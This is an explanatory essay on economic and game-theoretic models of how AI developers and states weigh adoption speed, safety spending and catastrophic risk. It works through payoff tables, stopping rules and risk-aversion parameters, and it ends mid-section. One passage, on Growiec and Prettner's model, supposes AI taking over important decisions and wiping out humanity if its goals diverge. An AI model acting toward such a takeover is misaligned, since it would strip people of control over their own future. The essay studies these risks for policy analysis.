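# How AI developers and states choose adoption and safety when they differ in concern about catastrophe

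## Who chooses, what they choose, and what greater concern can mean

Companies and governments that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) must decide both whether and when to adopt a system capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and how much to spend on preventing one. Economists and political scientists study these decisions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A catastrophe here means anything from economic ruin to human extinction. Nearly everyone would suffer from it, so whoever caused it would bear only part of the harm. Actors also disagree about the danger. Published estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ widely, and people who agree on the probability may still weigh the loss differently.

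In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can catch up. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that the leaders of other American AI firms soon voiced support, and that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort. On September 29, six AI and chip companies, including Google, OpenAI and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed (Gan, 2026, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*), so each company still decides for itself how fast to go.

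### The actors and their two choices

The actors may be firms or states. Fudenberg and Koh model two profit-maximising firms, and think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. Tan (2026) models two states in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. The mathematics is similar, but firms compete for profit, while states compete for military and economic dominance. What counts as a loss can also differ. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose only their own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also took social losses into account.

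Adoption means developing or deploying an AI system capable enough to carry catastrophic risk. In Tan's model, adoption is a single act, and players choose when to take it. In Fudenberg and Koh's, they choose a speed, anywhere from a full pause to a full race. In Gan's, adoption is the share of computing power ("compute") that a company puts into capability research. Safety investment means money, compute or time spent to lower the probability of catastrophe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) focus on this choice in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, where each player buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. None of the four models lets players choose both adoption and safety investment freely. For example, Gan holds safety spending fixed, and Jensen and colleagues do not let a player drop out of the race. A result about one choice therefore may not hold for the other.

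The two choices are linked by the safety tax, which is the performance or speed an actor gives up to make its system safer. Jensen and colleagues express it as an exponent that sets how fast safety falls as performance rises. If the exponent is 1, doubling performance halves the odds of a safe outcome unless the actor buys more safety. For example, odds of 19 to 1 (a 5 percent risk) fall to 9.5 to 1 (a risk of about 9.5 percent).

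The tax matters because the actors are in a contest. In a model, the contest determines how each actor's relative capability or speed affects its chance of winning the prize. Models differ in how much a lead improves that chance. In an early and influential model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) summarises, the competitor with the highest score wins outright, and every competitor can raise its score by cutting safety. Jensen and colleagues make the chance of winning proportional to performance, so a player with 60 percent of the total performance wins 60 percent of the time. In Gan's model, the chance depends on arrival dates. With Gan's fitted values, a company one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level.

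The catastrophe harms all the players, which is not true in every race model. In *To regulate or not* (2019), a developer that ignores safety may suffer a setback or disaster, but its rivals lose nothing. When the harm is shared, the total risk also depends on whose system can cause it. If each of two developers has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 9.75 percent when either system can cause one, but 5 percent when only the winner's system is ever powerful enough. Jensen and colleagues analyze both cases, and some of their conclusions differ between them.

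### One general payoff

Most of these models fit, with some simplification, into one expression for what an actor expects to get:

U = q(1 − P)V − P·L − C

- q is the actor's chance of winning the contest, and V is the prize. The factor (1 − P) is there because nobody collects a prize after a catastrophe.
- P is the probability of catastrophe. It depends on what every actor does.
- L is the loss that this actor counts if catastrophe comes.
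- C is what the actor spends on safety. The safety tax is a further cost, but it shows up as a lower q.

An actor that does not adopt has no chance of the prize and no safety bill. It still faces P·L if somebody else adopts.

In an example with invented numbers, developers A and B compete for a prize of 100. A catastrophe would cost each of them 200 and the rest of the world 1,000. Each can spend 5 on safety. If both do, the probability of catastrophe is 10 percent, and each developer that doesn't raises it by 3 percentage points. Each has a 50 percent chance of winning if they make the same choice, but if only one spends on safety, the other's chance rises to 55 percent.

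| | Probability of catastrophe | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pay for safety | 10% | 20.00 | 20.00 |
| Only B pays | 13% | 21.85 | 8.15 |
| Neither pays | 16% | 10.00 | 10.00 |

A best response is the choice that leaves an actor best off, given what the others do. If B pays, A does best by not paying, since 21.85 is more than 20. If B does not pay, A again does best by not paying, since paying alone would leave it with only 8.15, as it does B in the middle row. The same is true for B. Neither paying is therefore an equilibrium, or Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Both would be better off in the top row, where both pay, but neither can bring that about alone. Jensen and colleagues find the equilibria of their richer model in a similar way, using a computer program that repeatedly replaces each player's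 choice with its best response to the others' last choices until the choices stop changing.

A counts only its own loss, so it leaves out most of the harm. When A stops paying for safety, the probability of catastrophe rises by 3 percentage points, and everyone's combined expected catastrophe loss rises by 42, which is 3 percent of 1,400. A bears 6 of that. The other 36 is the risk externality, the part of the expected catastrophe loss that an actor's choice imposes on others without paying for it. Gan calls the same idea within an industry a hazard externality. With three equal companies, each counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

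To judge the outcome for everyone, economists imagine a planner who counts every actor's gains and losses. Tan's planner counts the loss from ruin twice, because two states suffer it. The result depends heavily on whose gains and losses are counted. Gan's benchmark of coordination maximises the companies' joint payoff. Gan distinguishes this from the social optimum because it leaves out benefits to customers and any losses beyond the companies' own stakes. In the example, A and B together get 40 if both pay for safety and 20 if neither does. Including the rest of the world's expected losses changes these totals to −60 and −140. A planner who counted those losses would want both developers to pay for safety, but would prefer that neither adopted the technology, unless the rest of the world also stood to gain from it.

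### Six ways to be more concerned

Concern is the weight an actor gives to AI catastrophe, and it can be greater in at least six ways. The table below shows how much A gains by not paying for safety when B does pay, changing one aspect of A's view at a time. A pays for safety when this gain is negative.

| A's concern | What changes in A's payoff | A's gain from not paying |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Risk is 10% if A pays, 13% if not | +1.85 |
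| Higher probability, all of the extra risk beyond A's reach | 15% if A pays, 18% if not | +1.60 |
| Higher probability, all risks scaled up by half | 15% if A pays, 19.5% if not | −2.23 |
| Safety harder to achieve (each payment removes 2 points) | 12% if A pays, 14% if not | +4.30 |
| Larger loss | L is 300 | −1.15 |
| Greater risk aversion | The prize counts as 25 | −0.29 |
| A tenth of full weight on the rest of the world | L is 300 | −1.15 |
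| Rival less safe (B's system adds 5 points) | 15% if A pays, 18% if not | +1.60 |

A higher probability of catastrophe both raises an actor's expected loss and lowers its chance of surviving to collect the prize. Whether this leads the actor to spend more on safety depends on how much of the extra risk the spending can remove, so even a very alarmed actor may see no use in it.

The belief that safety is harder to achieve concerns the link between C and P. Jensen and colleagues define a "safety-conscious" player as one who thinks that a given amount of compute yields little safety. If safety grows with the square root of compute, as in one of their cases, a player who thinks safety work is half as productive needs four times the compute to reach the same odds. That player might buy more compute or might give up. The economist Charles Jones finds both tendencies in *How Much Should We Spend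 to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), which models a whole society with no rivals. In his baseline, spending a year's entire national income would remove half of the removable risk, and the best policy is to spend 15.8 percent of income each year. If a year's income would remove only a fifth of the removable risk, the best share falls to 7.2 percent. If it would remove four fifths, the best share also falls, to 12.5 percent, because less money is needed.

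A larger loss is the simplest case. L goes up, and nothing else in the expression moves.

Greater risk aversion affects the choice mainly by lowering the value an actor places on the gains from AI. Economists describe risk aversion with a parameter θ, which sets how fast extra consumption loses value. Jones uses a θ of 2. Taking today's consumption as the unit, a tenfold rise then adds 0.9 to a person's wellbeing, a hundredfold rise adds 0.99, and no amount of wealth adds as much as 1. With a θ of 1, the gains are 2.3 and 4.6, and they have no ceiling. A strongly risk-averse actor therefore has little reason to risk its life for a vast fortune. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom applies the same kind of curve to years of healthy life instead of money, and finds that this generally justifies waiting longer before launching AI far beyond human ability.

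Giving other people more weight adds a share of their losses to L. In the table, counting a tenth of the world's loss of 1,000 has the same effect as a private loss of 300. In Jones's model, counting one future generation as large as the present one raises the best spending share from 15.8 to 29.5 percent. But other people can also gain from adoption. Bostrom counts only people who are already alive, many of whom would die of ordinary causes before a late launch could bring them better medicine. Concern for living strangers can therefore favour earlier adoption, while concern for later generations tends to favour waiting. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI able to do the full range of human mental work), concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity.

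The last kind of concern is about the rival. An actor that thinks its rival is less safe assigns a higher probability to catastrophe if the rival deploys first than if it does so itself. Tan calls the resulting incentive the saviour premium, the extra gain from deploying first, which equals the difference between the two probabilities times the loss. If A thinks that a first deployment by B would carry 5 points more risk than its own, deploying first is worth an extra 10 to A, in addition to the prize. The table shows that this distrust barely changes what A spends on safety. Its main effect is to give A a reason to adopt sooner.

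### Equal expected losses, unequal behaviour

Whether an actor spends on safety depends on how much of its expected loss from catastrophe, P·L, the spending would remove. A larger expected loss therefore doesn't by itself make one actor more concerned than another. In the table, three versions of A would each expect a catastrophe loss of 30 if it paid for safety. One sees a 10 percent chance of losing 300, and the other two see a 15 percent chance of losing 200. The first version and one of the other two pay for safety, but the third does not.

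Probability and loss are interchangeable in Jones's model, though the society it describes has no rival. Only the product of the two enters the calculation, so halving either the risk or the value of life lowers the best spending share to 8.3 percent.

When a state has a rival, a more likely catastrophe is no longer equivalent to a larger one with the same expected loss. Suppose there are two separate races in Tan's model, each between identical states, where the winner takes everything and deployment costs 72. In one race, the states see a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each loses 100. In the other, they see a 10 percent chance of one in which each loses 200. The expected loss is 20 in both. Under Tan's rule, a state deploys once the prize exceeds the deployment cost divided by the probability of a safe outcome, so the prize must exceed 90 in the first race and 80 in the second.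 The size of the loss doesn't affect this threshold because a state that holds back suffers its rival's catastrophe just the same, so the loss cancels when the state compares leading with following. The probability still matters because only a safe system yields a prize.

The loss cancels out only if the two states are equally safe, or at least believe they are. If they distrust each other's safety, the loss re-enters the comparison as the saviour premium, and a larger loss then speeds up deployment. The same distinctions matter for subsidies. In Jensen and colleagues' results, whether subsidised compute should go to the more concerned player depends partly on whether that player thinks safety is harder to achieve or disaster would be worse.

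### Differences of belief and differences of value

Three of the six kinds of concern are beliefs about facts: how probable catastrophe is, how hard safety is to achieve, and how safe the rival is. Risk aversion and the weight an actor gives to other people are values. The size of the loss involves both, because the number of people who would die is a question of fact and how bad their deaths would be is a value judgment. Two actors can differ in their values without either being mistaken, but if they disagree about facts, at least one is mistaken, and evidence can in principle settle the disagreement.

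Behaviour alone often cannot show which kind of difference explains a choice. In *Belief identification by proxy*, Tsakas (2023) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he does not recover. If money is worth the same to her either way, she must put the chance that he stays paralysed at 10 percent. If money is worth three times as much to her when he recovers, because they could enjoy it together, the same indifference implies a chance of 25 percent. The problem is especially severe for bets on an AI catastrophe, because money may be worth very little afterwards. Tsakas proposes asking about a related event in which the person has no separate stake, such as whether the husband received a trial drug or a placebo, and inferring the original belief from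 the answer.

The distinction matters most when somebody has to judge an outcome for everyone. The usual principle is that a policy is better if all the actors prefer it. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2025) discusses a weakness in this principle that economists call spurious unanimity, in which people agree because their differences in beliefs and tastes cancel out. In the paper's example, a reform gives one politician 30 in one state of the world and −70 in the other, and gives a second politician the reverse. Suppose that each is 80 percent sure of the state that suits them. Each then expects to gain 10, and both vote for the reform, but their combined result is −40 whichever state comes about. Two governments that both favour an early launch, each confident of winning the race, could be in the same position. Their agreement would be poor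 evidence that the launch is a good idea, because they cannot both be right about who wins.

The analysis starts with a single actor that has no rival, to find how much risk it would accept and how much safety it would buy. It then adds rivals and examines their contests over safety spending, deployment, pausing and pace. After that, it covers the planner's judgement, the choice of whom to subsidise, tax or inform, and how the models compare with the behaviour of people and companies.

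## The risk one actor would accept, and the safety it would buy, with no rival

Without a rival, the general payoff is much simpler. An actor that adopts AI and survives is sure of the prize, so q is 1. If it doesn't adopt, nobody does, and there is no catastrophe. The remaining questions are how large a risk the actor would accept for the benefits of AI and how much it would spend to reduce that risk. Economists usually study both questions for a whole society acting as one, so the actor imposes no risk on outsiders. Their answers give each actor's baseline before competition changes its choices.

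### When to stop using a dangerous technology

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers an AI that makes consumption grow at a rate g for as long as society uses it, but has a probability δ of killing everyone in each year of use. After T years, consumption per person has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and society has survived with probability e^(−δT). To keep the problem simple, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, after which the survivors enjoy the higher consumption forever. Society chooses T to maximise

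e^(−δT) · u(c₀e^(gT))

Here u(c) is the wellbeing, or utility, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption c, and death counts as zero. Population size and the discount rate only scale the whole expression, so they do not affect the choice.

Suppose that society has reached consumption c and is considering a little more use. Per extra year, the growth is worth g·c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. The risk costs δ·u(c), because with probability δ everyone loses everything. Society should carry on while the gain is larger than the cost and stop when the two are equal. Rearranging gives the stopping rule:

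u(c) / (c·u′(c)) = g/δ

The left side, which Jones calls v(c), is the value of a year of life, expressed in years of consumption. American policymakers commonly value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 a year, or about six times the average American's yearly consumption of $40,000, so v starts at 6. The right side is the growth society gets per unit of risk.

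In Jones's main example, g is 10 percent, five times the normal American rate, and δ is 1 percent, so the right side is 10. Society uses the AI until growing wealth has raised the value of a year of life, v, from 6 to 10. With log utility (a risk aversion parameter θ of 1), v rises one for one with the natural logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 percent a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), about 67 percent. Society therefore accepts about a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer.

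If δ is 2 percent instead, the right side is 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society never starts using AI. It starts only if the yearly risk is below 1.67 percent, which is 10 percent divided by 6. Jones says he made up both values of δ, and a reader could reasonably believe either. With log utility, a modest disagreement about the danger can therefore determine whether an actor uses AI for four decades or never.

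Higher risk aversion doesn't change the condition for starting to use the technology, because v begins at 6 in every version, but it greatly shortens the period of use. With a θ of 2, v(c) equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. Society stops when v reaches 10, which happens once consumption has risen 57 percent. That takes 4.5 years and carries a 4 percent risk of extinction. With a θ of 3, society stops after 2.4 years, having run a 2 percent risk.

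### The ceiling on wellbeing

The large difference between a θ of 1 and a θ of 2 arises because wellbeing has a ceiling only when θ is above 1. Economists call utility with such a ceiling bounded. When utility is unbounded, enough extra wealth can compensate for almost any risk. In Jones's version with a θ of 2, a year of life yields utility of 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. This equals 6 at today's consumption and approaches 7 as consumption grows without limit, so extra wealth from AI could raise the value of a year of life by at most a sixth.

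Jones then considers a single gamble, in which adopting AI either kills everyone at once or brings lasting benefits. The model discounts the future by 2 percent a year, half for impatience and half for deaths from ordinary causes. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year. With a θ of 2, the total discounted wellbeing on that path is 325. Growth of 10 percent a year raises it to about 342, and infinite consumption from the first day raises it to 350. The actor should take the gamble only if the chance of survival is better than 325/342 for fast growth, or 325/350 for infinite consumption. The highest acceptable risks are therefore 4.9 and 7.1 percent.

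| Risk aversion θ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

If θ is 1 or less, the actor would accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that economists mostly use values above 1.

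Even a very risk-averse actor might adopt if AI lengthens lives, as the last column of the table shows, because the ceiling limits only how good each year can be, and better medicine adds years. If AI also cut ordinary mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, life expectancy would double from 100 to 200 years. With a θ of 2, total wellbeing would rise to 458, and the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9 to 29 percent. Bostrom's case for an earlier launch is based on the same consideration, and he finds that giving extra weight to the worst off makes the best date earlier still.

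Caring more about the distant future can raise or lower the risk a society would accept. In the infinite-consumption case with a θ of 2, Jones lowers the discount rate so that later generations count for much more. The acceptable risk then falls from 7.1 to 3.1 percent without medical progress, because there is more future to lose, but rises from 30.4 to 91.2 percent if mortality is halved. The 91.2 percent figure depends on counting total wellbeing with an unchanged birth rate, so that longer lives also make the population grow permanently faster. Jones also tries a version with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, in which doubling everyone's lifespan doubles the population. In that version, a society that maximises total wellbeing would accept a risk of up to 50 percent, while somebody who gives the extra people no weight would accept less.

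### A much stricter estimate, and the reason for it

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask the same question about "transformative AI", meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. ("p(doom)" is common shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity.) In one future, people stay in charge and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. In the other, AI takes over the important decisions. Consumption then grows by 30 percent a year if the AI's goals match human welfare, but humanity dies out immediately if they don't. Growiec and Prettner assume that 30 percent growth requires a takeover because human decisions would otherwise slow the machines down.

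With a discount rate of 3 percent, their planner accepts an extinction risk of about 45 percent if θ is 1, 0.28 percent if θ is 1.5, and 0.001 percent if θ is 2. (One sentence in the paper gives the second figure as 0.0028 percent, but the table and the later discussion both give 0.28 percent.) Growiec and Prettner regard 1.5 as realistic. At that value, almost every probability of catastrophe that AI experts and executives have mentioned in public is far too high to accept.

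The fall from 45 percent to 0.001 percent is much steeper than in Jones's results, where a θ of 2 still allows a risk of 4.9 percent. The gap arises mostly because Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, whatever θ is, while Growiec and Prettner fix the ratio of today's consumption to the level at which life is worth nothing. Their published percentages fit a ratio of about 47,000, which makes the value of life rise very quickly with θ.

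| Risk aversion θ | Tolerated risk in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Tolerated risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | about 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | about 47,000 | 8% |

For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, the bottom row implies that a year of life is worth nearly $1.9 billion, far more than anyone's behaviour suggests. The last column combines Growiec and Prettner's growth and discount rates with Jones's value of life, and the tolerated risks are similar in size to his. Greater risk aversion still makes the actor much more cautious, but the claim that a realistic actor would refuse a risk of even 1 percent depends on a value of life far above the usual estimates.

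Timing also matters. Growiec and Prettner's planner would adopt even if extinction were certain, as long as it came at least 42 years after the takeover with a θ of 1, 196 years with a θ of 1.5, or 379 years with a θ of 2. If the yearly risk instead kept rising with the logarithm of consumption, a planner with a θ of 1.5 would never adopt.

A more patient planner accepts more risk if utility is unbounded and less if it is bounded. With a θ of 1, lowering the discount rate from 3 to 1 percent raises the tolerated immediate risk from 45 to 69 percent, because wellbeing keeps rising for as long as growth lasts. With a θ of 2, the same change lowers the tolerated risk from 0.0012 to 0.0007 percent, because growth soon adds little to wellbeing and a patient planner gives more weight to the future that a catastrophe would destroy.

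### What removing the risk is worth

An actor that has decided to adopt, or that cannot stop adoption, can still pay to make it safer. Growiec and Prettner calculate what share of consumption their planner would give up, every year and forever, to remove the danger completely. They report the results for a θ of 1, since with higher values the planner would give up almost everything or prefer not to build the AI at all. With 30 percent growth and a 3 percent discount rate, the shares are:

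- 92 percent, to avoid certain extinction in 100 years
- 87.5 percent, to avoid a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction
- 93.9 percent, to avoid that 10 percent chance and a further 10 percent chance, if humanity survives the takeover, of extinction 50 years later
- 25 percent, if both of those chances are 1 percent instead of 10.

Fast growth helps explain why these shares are so large. A planner who gives up 87.5 percent of consumption keeps an eighth of it, and consumption growing by 30 percent a year takes about seven years to grow eightfold. The planner is in effect agreeing to be seven years behind on a path to enormous wealth in return for removing a one-in-ten chance of death. The share also depends less on the value of life than the tolerated risks do. If life is valued at 6 years of consumption, the planner would still give up about 80 percent.

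Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety. They cite an estimate that spending on reducing catastrophic AI risks was about $50 million in 2020. That figure is old, but no plausible update would bring it near a quarter of world consumption. Willingness to pay is only an upper limit on what an actor should spend, though, because it measures what the actor would pay to eliminate the danger, and nobody knows how to do that.

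### How much safety to buy

Jones adds the missing piece, the effectiveness of spending, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* A single risk of extinction arrives after a "time of perils", which lasts ten years in the baseline. Until then, society can devote a share s of its income each year to safety. At the best share,

s/(1 − s) = (effectiveness of spending) × (remaining risk) × (value of remaining life)

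Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. The value of remaining life is about 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by $56,000). If effectiveness is only 0.01 and the risk is 1 percent, the right side is 1.8 percent, and the best share is almost the same.

For the full calculation, Jones assumes that the risk falls quickly at first as spending rises, then more slowly, towards a floor that no spending can lower. In the baseline, the risk starts at 1 percent and spending can remove at most half of it. The best share to spend is 15.8 percent of income, which removes two thirds of the removable risk and leaves a risk of 0.67 percent. If the risk starts at 2 percent, the best share is 23.2 percent. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best share is 5.9 percent.

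Jones also derives a test for whether to spend anything on safety. It uses the product of three numbers: the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's national income would eliminate, the number of years available, and the amount society would pay to eliminate all the removable risk, in years of income. If the product is below 1, even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. In the baseline it is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. It would fall below 1 if safety work were one-fifth as effective or if the starting risk were 0.1 percent.

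Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing them at random 10 million times. The starting risk ranges from 0 to 2 percent, the removable share of that risk from none to all, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time of perils from 5 to 20 years. He repeats the simulation for a modestly altruistic society that also counts one future generation, and for a selfish society whose starting risk may be as high as 10 percent.

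| Monte Carlo results | Selfish | Modestly altruistic | Selfish, higher possible risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average best share of income | 8.1% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the best share is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

Jones argues that even in the selfish case, most combinations of inputs justify spending at least 1 percent of income. He compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP.

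The annual shares are hard to reconcile with the assumptions behind them, however. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years costs about 1.6 years' income. In the baseline, it lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth about $33,000 per person, or less than five months of GDP per head, so the cost is about four times the benefit. This happens because the safety work adds up over ten years, but the model counts the spending only once when weighing it against the value of life. If the spending counts in all ten years, the optimal share of income under the same equations is zero at a starting risk of 1 percent, 8.3 percent at a risk of 5 percent, and 15.8 percent at a risk of 10 percent. The Monte Carlo averages are too high for the same reason.

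Heavy spending on safety can still be justified, but it needs stronger premises than Jones gives. One is a higher risk. In a survey he cites of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. The other is concern for people not yet born. At a starting risk of 1 percent, including his one future generation raises the corrected share from zero to about 5 percent. A selfish actor that believes the risk is around 1 percent, and that safety is as hard to buy as in the baseline, has little reason to pay for it even with no rival.

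### Why richer societies may be more cautious

So far θ and the probability of catastrophe have done most of the work, but income matters too. As people get richer, another unit of consumption means less to them, while being alive means at least as much. Jones points out that rich and poor people should therefore feel very differently about gambling on AI. His stopping rule makes this easy to quantify. An actor starts using the technology only if the yearly risk is below g divided by its own value of life. For growth of 10 percent, the highest acceptable yearly risks are:

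| Consumption relative to the US average | θ = 1 | θ = 2 | θ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| Equal | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Double | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

With a θ of 2, an actor with half the average American's consumption would accept five times the risk that an actor with twice the average would. The richer actor would look more concerned to an outside observer, even though both could have the same beliefs about the danger and the same attitude to risk. The calculation treats a country as its average citizen and assumes that AI would bring the same growth everywhere, so it is at best a rough guide to how governments differ.

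The same logic applies to one society over time. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) models a society whose technology keeps improving and which can give up some consumption for safety. New technology raises both the consumption that society could have and the yearly probability of catastrophe. Under the best policy, society gives up consumption until giving up slightly more would lose as much wellbeing as the added safety is worth. With a θ of 1.5, the wellbeing from a 1 percent rise in consumption halves each time consumption quadruples, while the value of the future rises towards a ceiling. A richer society therefore chooses a lower yearly risk.

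At first, when people are poor, they sacrifice nothing for safety, and the risk rises with technology. Later they sacrifice more and more, and the risk falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve that some economists draw for pollution. Whether the risk falls fast enough for society to have a chance of surviving indefinitely again depends on θ. If θ is above 1, the risk shrinks exponentially and there is such a chance. If θ is 1 or below, the risk shrinks too slowly or levels off, and catastrophe is eventually certain. In a simulation with a θ of 1.5 and a present risk of 0.1 percent a year, the risk peaks about 25 years from now and the chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent. Leaping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by 0.7 percentage points. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose some of these inputs to make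 the curve easy to see, so the percentages illustrate the mechanism and are not forecasts.

The models of a single gamble assume that an actor can make itself safe by refusing. In the 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner object that standing still is also dangerous if any risky technology already exists. Further development can then lower the total risk by bringing forward technical solutions, or the wealth that makes people willing to pay for safety. They find that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high. A lone actor that accepted this argument would adopt AI at a higher risk than Jones's cutoffs allow, provided that AI did help with the other dangers. Growiec and Prettner doubt that this would change much, because they think the risk from AI is several orders of magnitude larger than the background risks it might reduce. They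 also point out that AI could make some of those risks worse, for example by designing pathogens.

### Whether attitudes to money reveal attitudes to extinction

In all of these models, θ describes both how much people dislike gambling with their income and how much they want to spread consumption evenly over time. It also determines what risk of extinction they should accept. Estimates of θ come from individuals' choices about ordinary consumption, so applying them to extinction is a large extrapolation. Someone who gambles freely with money might still be horrified by extinction, and the reverse is also possible.

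Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that it is not obvious how a person's wish to smooth consumption relates to prudence about existential risk, or how such attitudes add up across a population. They call this uncharted territory and ask readers to treat their results with caution. They suggest that future research use Epstein–Zin–Weil preferences, a more general kind of utility function with separate parameters for attitudes to risk and to timing. This would only partly meet the objection, because setting the risk parameter would still require evidence about how people feel about extinction.

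In Jones's model, a 10 percent chance that everyone dies is exactly as bad as the certain death of 10 percent of the population, because each person faces the same odds. Jones notes that many people feel that extinction is worse, and that accounting for this could lower the acceptable risks. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives one possible reason for the feeling, which is that people can partly or fully hedge against their own deaths by having children, but not against human extinction.

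Regarding extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths could reverse the decision to adopt. The actor with log utility would run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it regarded extinction as twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths, and its attitude to money stayed the same, its value of life in the stopping rule would start at 12 instead of 6. That is already above the threshold of 10, so it would never adopt.

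In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner reply that any systematic extra weight on extinction would add to the discount rate, and that they already try a wide range of discount rates. This reply works poorly for an immediate risk, because discounting changes how much later years count, and an extinction on the first day is not delayed. In their results with a θ of 1.5, raising the discount rate from 3 to 5 percent leaves the tolerated risk at 0.28 percent. With a θ of 2, the same change makes the planner slightly more tolerant of extinction, when extra aversion should make it less tolerant.

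In *The Paradox of Doom*, Growiec and Prettner argue that the threat of extinction makes people more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. Suppose that a person discounts the future at 1 percent a year and then comes to believe in an extinction risk of 2 percent a year. Their effective discount rate rises to about 3 percent, and a benefit 20 years away falls from 82 to 55 percent of its immediate value. Safety research loses value in the same way if it takes decades to pay off. In Jones's spending model, a greater danger usually makes people more willing to invest, because the risk comes once and spending directly reduces it. An alarmed actor's willingness to invest in safety therefore depends partly on whether it expects one dangerous period that it can get through or a permanent threat.

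The decision may depend on the θ of a few leaders rather than that of the average citizen. Growiec and Prettner expect a few political leaders or heads of AI companies to decide, and judge from these people's public appearances and careers that they have exceptionally little aversion to existential risk. In slides for a July 2025 talk, Jones similarly wonders, next to his result for log utility, whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". Neither offers measurements. If they are right, calculations with a θ of 1 fit the decision-makers better than those with a θ of 1.5 or 2, even if most people who would bear the risk are far more cautious.

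## Safety spending when the harm to others carries no price

An actor with rivals spends less on safety than a planner would want, because part of the harm it risks would fall on others. The size of the shortfall depends on whether its spending also makes other systems safer and whether safety lowers its chance of winning the contest.

### Each actor protects its own system

The illustration below uses invented numbers and leaves out the prize. Two actors each run an AI system that could cause a catastrophe. If an actor spends x on safety, the probability that its system causes one is

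p = 20% × e^(−0.5x)

Each system has a 20 percent risk of causing a catastrophe if nothing is spent on its safety, and each unit of spending removes about 39 percent of the remaining risk. A catastrophe would mean a loss of 100 for actor 1 and 20 for actor 2. For simplicity, the total risk is the sum of the risks from the two systems.

Extra spending lowers the risk p at a rate of 0.5p per unit, which is worth 0.5p·L to an actor that would lose L. The actor spends until this benefit falls to 1, the price of a unit, so it chooses p = 2/L. Actor 1 spends 4.6 and lowers its system's risk to 2 percent, while Actor 2 spends 1.4 and lowers its system's risk to 10 percent. A planner would count both actors' losses and spend 5.0 on each system, lowering each system's risk to 2/120, or about 1.7 percent.

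Actor 1's safety spending is 0.4 below the planner's figure and actor 2's is 3.6 below, so actor 2, the less concerned of the two, accounts for about nine tenths of the total shortfall. Actor 2's system imposes an expected loss of 10 on actor 1 but only 2 on actor 2.

How far the total risk falls also depends heavily on which actor becomes more concerned. If actor 1's loss doubled to 200, or actor 2's doubled to 40, that actor would spend another 1.4. The total risk would fall from 12 to 11 percent in the first case and to 7 percent in the second. Neither actor reacts to the other's choice, because the rule p = 2/L contains only the actor's own loss.

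Moving to the planner's choice would reduce the two actors' combined costs (spending plus expected losses) from 20.4 to 13.9. But actor 2's own costs would rise from 3.8 to 5.6, so it would refuse unless somebody paid it. Actor 1 would save 8.3, more than enough to cover actor 2's increase of 1.8. Jensen and colleagues study a related remedy, subsidies for safety.

### Safety that everyone shares

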